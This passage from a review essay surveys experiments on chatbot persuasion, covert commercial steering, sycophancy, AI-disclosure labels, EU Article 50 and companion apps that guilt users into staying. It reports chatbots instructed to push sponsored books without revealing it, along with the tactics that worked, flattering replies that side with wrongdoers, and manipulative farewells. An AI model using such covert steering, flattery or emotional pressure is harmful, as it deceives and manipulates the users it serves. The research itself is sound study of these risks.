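Agreement and praise also have different effects. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot and found that agreement lowered reactance, while praise raised trust by making the chatbot feel more like a social partner. A chatbot that did both seemed less authentic and was trusted less. In the flood experiment, by contrast, combining warmth and tailoring did no worse than using either alone. So combining friendly cues doesn't reliably strengthen their effect or make people suspicious.

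Politeness helped in one experiment and warmth didn't in the other, most likely because only the first experiment started with a chatbot that gave orders. Cox and colleagues replaced an order with a suggestion, which removed an obvious source of reactance. Yazan and colleagues added compliments to an assistant they had told not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. Its answers only encouraged participants to reconsider the budget, so the compliments had little reactance to remove, but they could still make the assistant seem less serious.

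If this explanation is right, a softer style would have helped the flood assistant had it told people that they must reject the budget, and the polite dinner chatbot would have gained little or nothing by adding "Great choice!" and a row of emojis to its suggestion.

The experiments differ in the outcomes they measured as well as the cues they varied. Warmth made people trust Gemini slightly more, but that study did not test whether they would follow its advice. In the flood experiment, warmth affected opinions but had no detectable effect on trust or decisions. Friendly small talk did change what people did for Adam and colleagues' bank chatbot, but the chatbot was asking them to fill in a questionnaire. Liking someone is a good reason to do them that kind of favour, but not to conclude that a flood budget is too large.

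The friendly phone assistant combines several of these cues. Telling the buyer that the choice is hers, without giving any commands, is the most likely to make her feel free to choose. The compliment might make her trust the assistant a little more, have no effect, or put her on her guard. Accurate information about the contracts would probably increase her trust more than the greeting and compliment combined, even if the assistant used that information to sell her the middle plan.

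## Experiments on whether people notice they are being steered

In most of the experiments on tone, the chatbot's aim was visible to users. The dinner chatbot suggested vegetables, and the flood assistant argued against the experts. When a shopping assistant hides its aim, researchers can ask customers what they noticed and compare their answers with what the assistant was promoting.

### Sponsored books

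In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested whether people notice they are being steered. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They picked a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

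About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop:

- a search page that listed sponsored books first
- a neutral chatbot that also showed the sponsored book first but described every book in the catalogue's own words
- a persuading chatbot, with instructions to push sponsored books strongly and never mention the sponsorship
- a labelled chatbot that pushed just as strongly, but with a warning beforehand that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each one
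- a subtle chatbot, with instructions to push sponsored books without anyone noticing

The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models, which did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of every book the shop had shown them and marked the ones it had seemed to favour. Their detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored. Anyone who said no scored zero.

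| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The detection score is roughly the share of people who noticed bias multiplied by their accuracy. For the persuading chatbot, this is 0.223 × 0.801, or about 17.9%. The score is low mainly because most people noticed no bias. The few who did could usually say which books the chatbot had favoured.

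About 11% of people reported bias even with the search page and the neutral chatbot, and they were not much better than chance at naming the sponsored books. A few people apparently report bias whatever they have seen. They can only be a minority of those who reported bias in the persuading chatbot, because otherwise that group would have named the sponsored books with well below 80% accuracy.

These figures also give a minimum for how many people the chatbot steered without their reporting bias. The persuading chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral one, but only 22% of its users reported noticing any bias. Even if it steered all of those users, at least another 12% must have changed their choice without reporting bias. The true number is probably higher. The same calculation gives no minimum for the labelled and subtle chatbots,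 because in both cases more people reported bias than the chatbot can be shown to have steered.

The labelled version shows a weakness in the question itself. About 60% of its users said they had noticed no bias, although they had read a warning and the labels were on the screen. They are unlikely to have all missed the labels. Some may have thought that an advertisement isn't biased if it is labelled as one. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot talked about the books.

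"Bias" also implies unfairness, so the question may have missed some people who did notice the chatbot's enthusiasm. A shopper who reads an enthusiastic description of one thriller and a lukewarm description of the next may well see that the chatbot prefers the first, but conclude that it is the better book and miss the actual reason for the recommendation. Asking "Which book did the assistant most want you to choose?" and then "Why?" would show whether people noticed only the recommendation or also the reason for it.

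The warning and labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with effects from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so labels may still help somewhat. But even a 15-point fall would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than the neutral one. The labels barely changed what the chatbot wrote, although it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

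### What concealment cost

The subtle chatbot's steering was harder to notice than the persuading chatbot's, but it was also much less persuasive. Users of the subtle chatbot chose sponsored books 20.5 percentage points less often than users of the persuading one.

The transcripts suggest why. The persuading chatbot described sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language almost every time, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. It often linked them to the shopper's own tastes. It also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored book. That association may not be causal, because the chatbot adapted its tactics to each conversation, and some shoppers may have drawn out more of them. Still, a dull sentence about a rival book could plausibly have a large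 effect on what shoppers choose, and few would think to complain about it.

The subtle chatbot had instructions to keep its descriptions similar in length, and it wrote only 29 extra words about sponsored books. It also dropped most of the flat descriptions and about half of the personal appeals. Such differences statistically account for more than 90% of the persuasion it lost.

The subtle chatbot's steering seems to have been harder to notice mainly because it persuaded less. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading one raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points and detection by 14.3, while the subtle one raised them by 13.8 and 5.9. Both gained about 2.4 points in sponsored choices for every point of detection, so these results give no evidence that the models found tactics shoppers are especially bad at spotting. A company that fears exposure might still prefer the subtle version,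 since it sold far more sponsored books than the neutral chatbot and fewer than one in six of its users reported any bias.

Salvi and colleagues did not vary social cues, so their results do not show whether a friendly manner makes steering harder to notice. Their closest comparison replaced the search page with a neutral chatbot. This had no significant effect on choices or detection, so conversation alone seems to have added little. The persuading chatbot was more enthusiastic and more personal, but it also criticized the alternatives, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. To test the effect of friendliness, researchers would need to give a warm chatbot and a plain one the same sales instructions and the same facts about each book, then ask users of both the same questions about bias.

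### Second thoughts after the truth came out

After the shopping task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in should have readily taken the money.

But roughly two-thirds of participants took the dollar in every version, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The result shows that participants valued the books they had been talked into about as much as the books they had found themselves. It also shows that few of them felt strongly about any book, and people are probably easier to steer when they don't much care about the outcome.

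The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose, told participants which books were sponsored, and let them choose between book and dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuading versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page. With the persuading chatbot, 26 people gave up their book, about one in six of those who had first kept it, and 5 switched from the dollar to the book.

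The researchers interpret this fall as reactance. They may be right, but they did not measure anger, negative thoughts or a perceived threat to freedom. A simpler explanation is that someone who learns that the glowing description of her book was advertising has good reason to think less of the book, even if she feels no anger or threat to her freedom.

Two of the results also fit reactance poorly. The neutral chatbot did not try to persuade anyone, yet its users gave up their books too, and the difference between its 3.2 points and the persuading chatbot's 5.2 could easily be due to chance. The labelled chatbot's users already knew about the sponsorship, so if secrecy angered people, fewer of them should have switched. The researchers reply that the debriefing described the steering much more fully than the labels had. That is reasonable, but a full description of how a chatbot manipulated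 people also hints that a self-respecting participant ought to switch.

Comparing people who had chosen sponsored books with people who had not would help explain why people switched to cash after the debriefing. If only those with sponsored books switched, they were probably revising their opinion of the book. If the others switched too, they were probably annoyed with the shop, because the debriefing gave them no reason to like their own book less.

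The fall, whatever it means, came only after the researchers had revealed the steering. People seem to have found the persuading chatbot pleasant while it was steering them. They rated their experience with it 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral chatbot and higher than with the search page (3.85).

### Writing assistants with built-in opinions

Shoppers at least know they are reading recommendations. A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences doesn't recommend anything, so its users have even less reason to look for an aim behind it.

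In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text, with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word, ask for new ones or ignore them.

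The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support the position it favoured. It also affected the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The slant in the posts was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences, so laziness doesn't fully explain it.

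People were less likely to notice the steering when the assistant agreed with them. Only 10% then said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% when it disagreed with them. Even when it disagreed, more than half still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. These figures are a little ambiguous, since a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. The researchers also asked about people's earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced the answers.

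Jakesch and colleagues separately asked participants whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking. About 34% of those it agreed with said that it had, compared with about 20% of those it disagreed with. The participants least likely to notice the assistant's slant were therefore the most likely to report that it had influenced them. Noticing that a tool has an opinion is evidently a different skill from noticing that it has affected one's own, so a test of one is a poor measure of the other.

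*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools with an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. Their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a plain list before writing had less effect than the live suggestions.

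About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggested text, yet their opinions were also closer to its position. They had presumably read the suggestions as they appeared, so a suggestion can influence people who don't use it. However, these people chose not to use the suggestions, so they may have differed from the others before they started writing.

The second experiment avoided this kind of problem by recording people's opinions weeks beforehand. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not change. Most people who used the assistant considered it reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

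This time the researchers also told some participants about the bias, either before they wrote or straight after, but the shift was no smaller in either case.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, offered Dolan three possible reasons why writing changes opinions. People may adjust their views to fit what they have just written, they may infer their views from it, or the suggested arguments may simply come to mind more easily afterwards. The second is also the usual explanation for the foot-in-the-door technique. The experiments did not test which explanation is right, but a warning would plausibly do little under any of them. By the time a participant answers the survey, she is thinking about an essay she wrote herself rather than what a biased assistant told her, and the warning didn't identify which parts of the essay to distrust.

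Warnings can work on other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with advice from an AI that was wrong about some of them, then classified more without it. People normally repeat such an AI's mistakes in their own later judgements, but they did so less when warned about errors. The warning may have worked because participants could check the AI's advice against each sample, whereas an essay on the death penalty offers nothing comparable to check.

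### Friendliness as a hidden technique

Users could in principle identify what a salesperson or a biased writing tool favours. Friendliness and praise are harder to recognise as influence because people often offer them without wanting anything. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK how they would see such techniques. Participants imagined a conversation with someone who wanted their money, their unpaid work, or their help in stealing from an employer. They then rated 40 techniques this person might use. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

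| Technique | Hidden intentions | Harm | Lack of choice | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being friendly and helpful | 5.06 | 2.11 | 2.94 | 4.23 |
| Humour | 4.75 | 2.22 | 2.72 | 3.45 |
| Compliments, praise or flattery | 4.13 | 2.39 | 2.65 | 3.08 |
| Logical reasons | 3.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 | 4.17 |
| Threats | 1.71 | 6.17 | 4.31 | 2.70 |

Participants rated friendliness as the best of the 40 techniques at hiding the speaker's intentions, and also as the least harmful and the most effective. They thought compliments left them more choice than any other technique. They saw the harsh techniques as obvious and the gentle ones as covert, whereas philosophers usually describe persuasion as open and manipulation as hidden.

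The survey shows what influence people expect to miss, which may differ from what they actually miss. Participants knew from the start that the speaker wanted something. A joke can work without revealing what that is, but a threat hardly can. Participants also imagined a person, not a chatbot. Users of a chatbot that is friendly to everyone about everything might become suspicious sooner, or might stop thinking about its friendliness at all.

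Muir and colleagues also compared the 21 participants with the strongest general tendency towards reactance with the 16 who had the weakest. The high-reactance group rated the techniques as more covert, more harmful and more effective, although the researchers had thought this group might find a speaker's intentions more obvious. If the result is right, people who dislike being told what to do may also be wary of charm. But the differences were tiny, and the analysis appears to treat each person's many ratings as if they came from different people, so the result needs a larger test.

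### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's wedding after a quarrel, and it replies that he was right to protect his peace. The chatbot hasn't told him to do anything, and he can still ring his sister and apologise, though he may feel less need to. Brehm's theory gives no reason to expect him to resist, because all his earlier options are still open.

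Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophantic replies were. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had voted that the writer of each post was at fault, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

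The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and a reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. They answered questions as if they were that person. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. The table shows how ratings on seven-point scales differed between those who got approval and those who did not.

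| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the quality of the approving replies about 9% higher, trusted the approving chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, which is close to the opposite of reactance.

Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of advice, so some of the gap may come from the less flattering chatbot making people doubt themselves. A group that thought about the conflict without any chatbot would show how much each kind of advice contributed. The second experiment also had no forum to vote on who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel they had nothing to apologise for. The repair measure recorded what people said they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

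The first experiment gave the replies either a human-like or a machine-like style, and approval had its effects in both. On this evidence, a chatbot doesn't need much personality to flatter someone effectively, as long as it tells them they were right.

The approving chatbot's omissions may matter as much as its praise. It was less likely than the other chatbot to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. A user who had quarrelled with his sister could easily notice that the chatbot was being nice about him and still not notice that it was leaving her out.

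The experiments in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of pointing out a chatbot's flattery, rather than asking people whether they had noticed it. In them, 2,610 people used a sycophantic chatbot to discuss a real conflict. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout. The first said the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

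The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings about agreement made people trust the chatbot a little less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The title contrasts perceptions with influence more sharply than the data justify, though. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the significant drop of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to count an effect as absent only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and neither warning about agreement met that standard for people's belief that they were right. The longer warning did meet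 it for willingness to repair the relationship, so the evidence that it failed there is stronger.

The warnings also left people feeling just as understood, validated and cared for by the chatbot. The researchers suspect that sycophancy works partly through these feelings, which a warning about accuracy doesn't change, and they cite earlier research in which flattery swayed people who knew it was insincere. They also suggest that users assume such a warning applies to someone else. Participants in the British survey thought flattery would be fairly unlikely to work on them, which gives this second explanation some support.

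## Experiments with labels and warnings

Warnings did little to reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant or a flattering chatbot, but a warning's effect may depend on its content. Users given an identity disclosure learn only that they are dealing with an AI, while those given an intent disclosure also learn what the AI has been instructed to persuade them of, and how.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

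Telling customers that a caller was a chatbot had a large effect in an early field experiment. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who each received a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Of those called by the chatbot, some learned what it was at the start of the call, some learned later, and some never did.

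Luo and colleagues report that a chatbot sold as much as proficient workers, and about four times as much as inexperienced ones, when customers were not told it was a chatbot. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, which would leave the chatbot selling slightly less than the inexperienced workers.

Customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. Their reaction seems to reflect a low opinion of machines more than a sense of lost freedom. Some customers may also have hung up before the chatbot could persuade them. The drop was smaller among customers with more experience of AI, so it may well have shrunk since 2019. Disclosure had a much smaller effect on the Chinese truck drivers, though they only had to respond to the call, not buy anything.

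Experiments on opinions have mostly found that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers labelled them as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left them unlabelled. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and by about 1 point compared with the human label. Neither difference was significant, although older readers seemed to respond worse to the AI label than to the human one.

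About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. The label changed what many people believed about the author, but not how much the message persuaded them. However, the label described the AI as an expert, and a less flattering label might have had more effect.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested conversations instead of single messages. Their 955 participants each believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims. The drop did not differ significantly between the two introductions,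 or when the chatbot sounded more human.

Of the people told that their partner was an "expert", only 45% clearly described the partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. *Just the Facts* (2026) suggests why the source might matter so little in these conversations. It links larger drops in conspiracy beliefs to factual argument, which people can use regardless of who supplies it, rather than to rapport.

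Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method but got a different result. They recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory each person believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among people who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

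Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, partly because some of the Eindhoven experiments linked fewer social cues to less reactance. Participants felt that the AI threatened their freedom somewhat more than the supposed human did, although the chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Counterarguing did not differ significantly. Participants also considered the AI less neutral, and this perception statistically accounted for much more of the gap in persuasion than the perceived threat to freedom did.

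The measured gap may be too large, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The sample sizes imply that these were about a third of everyone in that group. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would shrink the gap from about 6 points to less than 2. Ballot and colleagues found that the removed participants were similar to the rest in age, education and initial beliefs, but people who see through a deception may still be harder to persuade.

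The researchers suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people than most conspiracy theories do, or because people have become warier of chatbots. Both explanations are plausible. An experiment that varied both the topic and the label could test the first.

### Showing people the instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* directly compares identity disclosure with intent disclosure. In July 2026, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose issues on which AI had been fairly persuasive in an earlier experiment. The chatbot was told to persuade people with facts and evidence, without telling them it was trying to do so. The researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

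A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card that carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and said they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The last third saw the same card with added text, which said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide its aim. The added text also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted part of its instructions word for word. The chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

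In the table, the five ratings take account of participants' initial opinions.

| Outcome | No label | AI label | AI label and instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
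| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label had no detectable effect on persuasion. To check that they had not missed one, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test, having decided in advance to treat anything smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically no effect. The equivalence test uses two ordinary tests to check whether the data rule out both a drop and a rise of 3.7 points or more.

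The data ruled out both. After adjustment for initial opinions, the estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label might still lower persuasion by 2 points, about a sixth of the total shift, but probably not by much more.

Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it correctly, so they had not overlooked it. But it gave them almost no new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said that they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the unlabeled group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

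Gallegos and colleagues' result needs a different explanation, because many of their readers did not know that an AI had written the message until they saw the label. Most likely, knowing that a speaker is a machine reveals little about what its owner wants. The woman choosing a phone contract knows that she is chatting with software, but not that the company earns most from the middle plan.

Showing people the instructions cut persuasion roughly in half. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 issues, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the average. The drop was also similar in the more persuadable half of the issues and the less persuadable half.

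Only 79% of the people who saw the instructions correctly remembered the disclosure. If the card had no effect on the rest, it lowered persuasion by about 8.6 points among those who remembered the disclosure, leaving perhaps a third of the original effect.

### Reactance or calmer scrutiny

The people who saw the instructions resisted more. They argued back more in their heads, considered the chatbot more manipulative and felt colder towards it. They were also about twice as likely to write something like "not convinced" in the chat. But on a seven-point scale, their anger was only 0.13 points higher than that of people who saw the AI label alone, and the difference was not significant. Average anger stayed below 2 in every group.

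In Dillard and Shen's model, reactance combines anger and negative thoughts. Here only the negative thoughts clearly increased, and they may reflect careful reading rather than opposition. One of the three counterarguing statements was "I looked for flaws in the arguments", which a careful reader could agree with even after finding none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure perceived threat to freedom, and perceived manipulation is a poor substitute for it.

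Reactance could explain at most about a third of the drop in persuasion, according to a rough estimate based on the pooled studies of written messages. Compared with the AI label alone, the instructions raised anger by 0.11 standard deviations and counterarguing by 0.31. If anger and counterarguing reduce persuasion as much as anger and negative thoughts do in the pooled studies, these increases would together lower it by about 0.08 standard deviations, while the actual drop was 0.25.

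Most of the remaining drop could be simple discounting, as when a juror gives less weight to a closing speech because a lawyer is paid to make it. The juror can do this without getting angry or thinking of a rebuttal. After a card had told them that the chatbot would try to change their minds, some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that it had, which would mean the disclosure affected their answers more than their opinions.

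One result fits reactance better than calm scrutiny. People who saw the instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them. Brehm thought disparaging the source was one way people restore a freedom. However, people can disapprove of a campaign that tells its chatbot to hide its aims without feeling that their own freedom is threatened. Calm scrutiny describes the results better overall, and a study that measured only anger would have missed nearly all of this resistance.

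DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also found that people resisted by arguing. Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to correct it. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version also included a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

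The strongest warning reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28%. It also led them to write and argue more, with little sign of disengaging. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than a vaguer notice about bias did, which supports the idea that people need to know which way a chatbot leans before they can correct for it.

The same experiment shows that a warning can do harm. ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and argued for the consensus among academic economists, so people who resisted its arguments kept more of their misconceptions. The researchers also told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about the training data, and at most one version could have been right. A warning can evidently make people suspicious without helping them judge an argument better.

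It is therefore hard to say whether the persuasion that remained in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is a bad sign. The chatbot made about two checkable factual claims per message, so people may have had good reason to change their minds about a policy they had hardly considered. They may also have been unable to disregard arguments they knew were one-sided. Either way, they noticed an attempt to influence them, did not much mind it, and were somewhat persuaded.

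### What Article 50 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not their intent. Under the 2026 amended wording in the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people must design them so that users "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The information must be clear and accessible, and users must receive it no later than the first interaction.

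Providers need not tell users that they are dealing with an AI when this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The duty also doesn't cover systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public can use them to report a crime. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced only the paragraph of Article 50 on codes of practice and left the duty for chatbots unchanged.

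Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The same page shows that organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions must tell them that the system is operating, but need not say what it is for.

Under the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the "obvious" exception applies only when an average user would have almost no doubt that they are interacting with an AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be sufficient, but riskier uses, such as AI companions and financial advice, will probably need reminders.

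The guidelines come closest to intent disclosure when they cover AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Under the guidelines, these agents should disclose what they are and whom they are acting for. An agent that says it works for the phone company gives the buyer a hint about its motives, but it doesn't have to mention the middle plan.

Article 50 will probably do little to make ordinary chatbots less persuasive, since most users already know they are talking to a machine. But it has other aims, including preventing fraud and impersonation. A notice is likely to matter more on the telephone, where an artificial voice can pass for a person. Luo's sales calls and Ballot's conversations suggest that a company can gain by letting people believe they are talking to a human.

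Separate laws against manipulation and misleading sales practices still apply to chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would also like disclosure rules to draw on the EU's regulation on political advertising, which does not cover chatbots. That regulation requires advertisements to include the sponsor's name and, if personal data is used to target people, an explanation of how it is used.

### Whether intent disclosure would work in practice

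An intent disclosure might not halve persuasion in everyday use. Participants saw the card once and had to keep it on screen for at least ten seconds. Someone who saw a similar card every morning would probably stop reading it. The Commission's guidelines mention this "banner blindness" as a danger of too many notices.

The disclosure also depends on the company being honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they had set it up themselves. A phone company could write, perhaps truthfully, that its assistant "helps you find the right plan" and leave out which plan it prefers. Companies can also shape an assistant's behaviour through training, which a card that quotes only the instructions would not reveal. The researchers conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

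The card said that the chatbot had been instructed not to reveal its aim, and this may have put people on their guard more than anything else on the card. The experiment tested the whole card at once, so it can't show how much that sentence mattered. A company whose chatbot argued openly for a policy would have no such instruction to disclose, so its card might reduce persuasion less.

Finally, people outside an experiment can close the window when they read that a chatbot is meant to change their minds. Participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat to finish a paid survey, and they dropped out at similar rates whether or not they saw the instructions. Those who saw them wrote slightly more messages, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0 in the unlabelled group.

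If many users left the chat after seeing the disclosure, the campaign would lose more influence than the experiment suggests. The people who stayed might be the most receptive, so an analysis of completed conversations could make the disclosure look less effective than it was. Users who leave may also miss useful information. A phone buyer who closes the chat escapes the sales pitch but may never find out which plan covers roaming.

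## What deployed chatbots and companion apps show

Closing the chat is the simplest way to escape a persuasive chatbot, but some commercial chatbots make it harder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Most earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or paid extras, so the companies that run them benefit from longer conversations.

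The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched 25,658 conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early web chatbot, in 11.5% of those on the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Among the longest conversations, the share passed 50%. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, although longer conversations also contain more text in which the search could find a "bye". Either way, many users announce that they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to respond.

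### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They held 200 conversations on each app, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges, they sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

Manipulative replies appeared in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. In Harvard University's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls the result "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". The announcement of his April 2026 webinar, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, repeats the main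 findings.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
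| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
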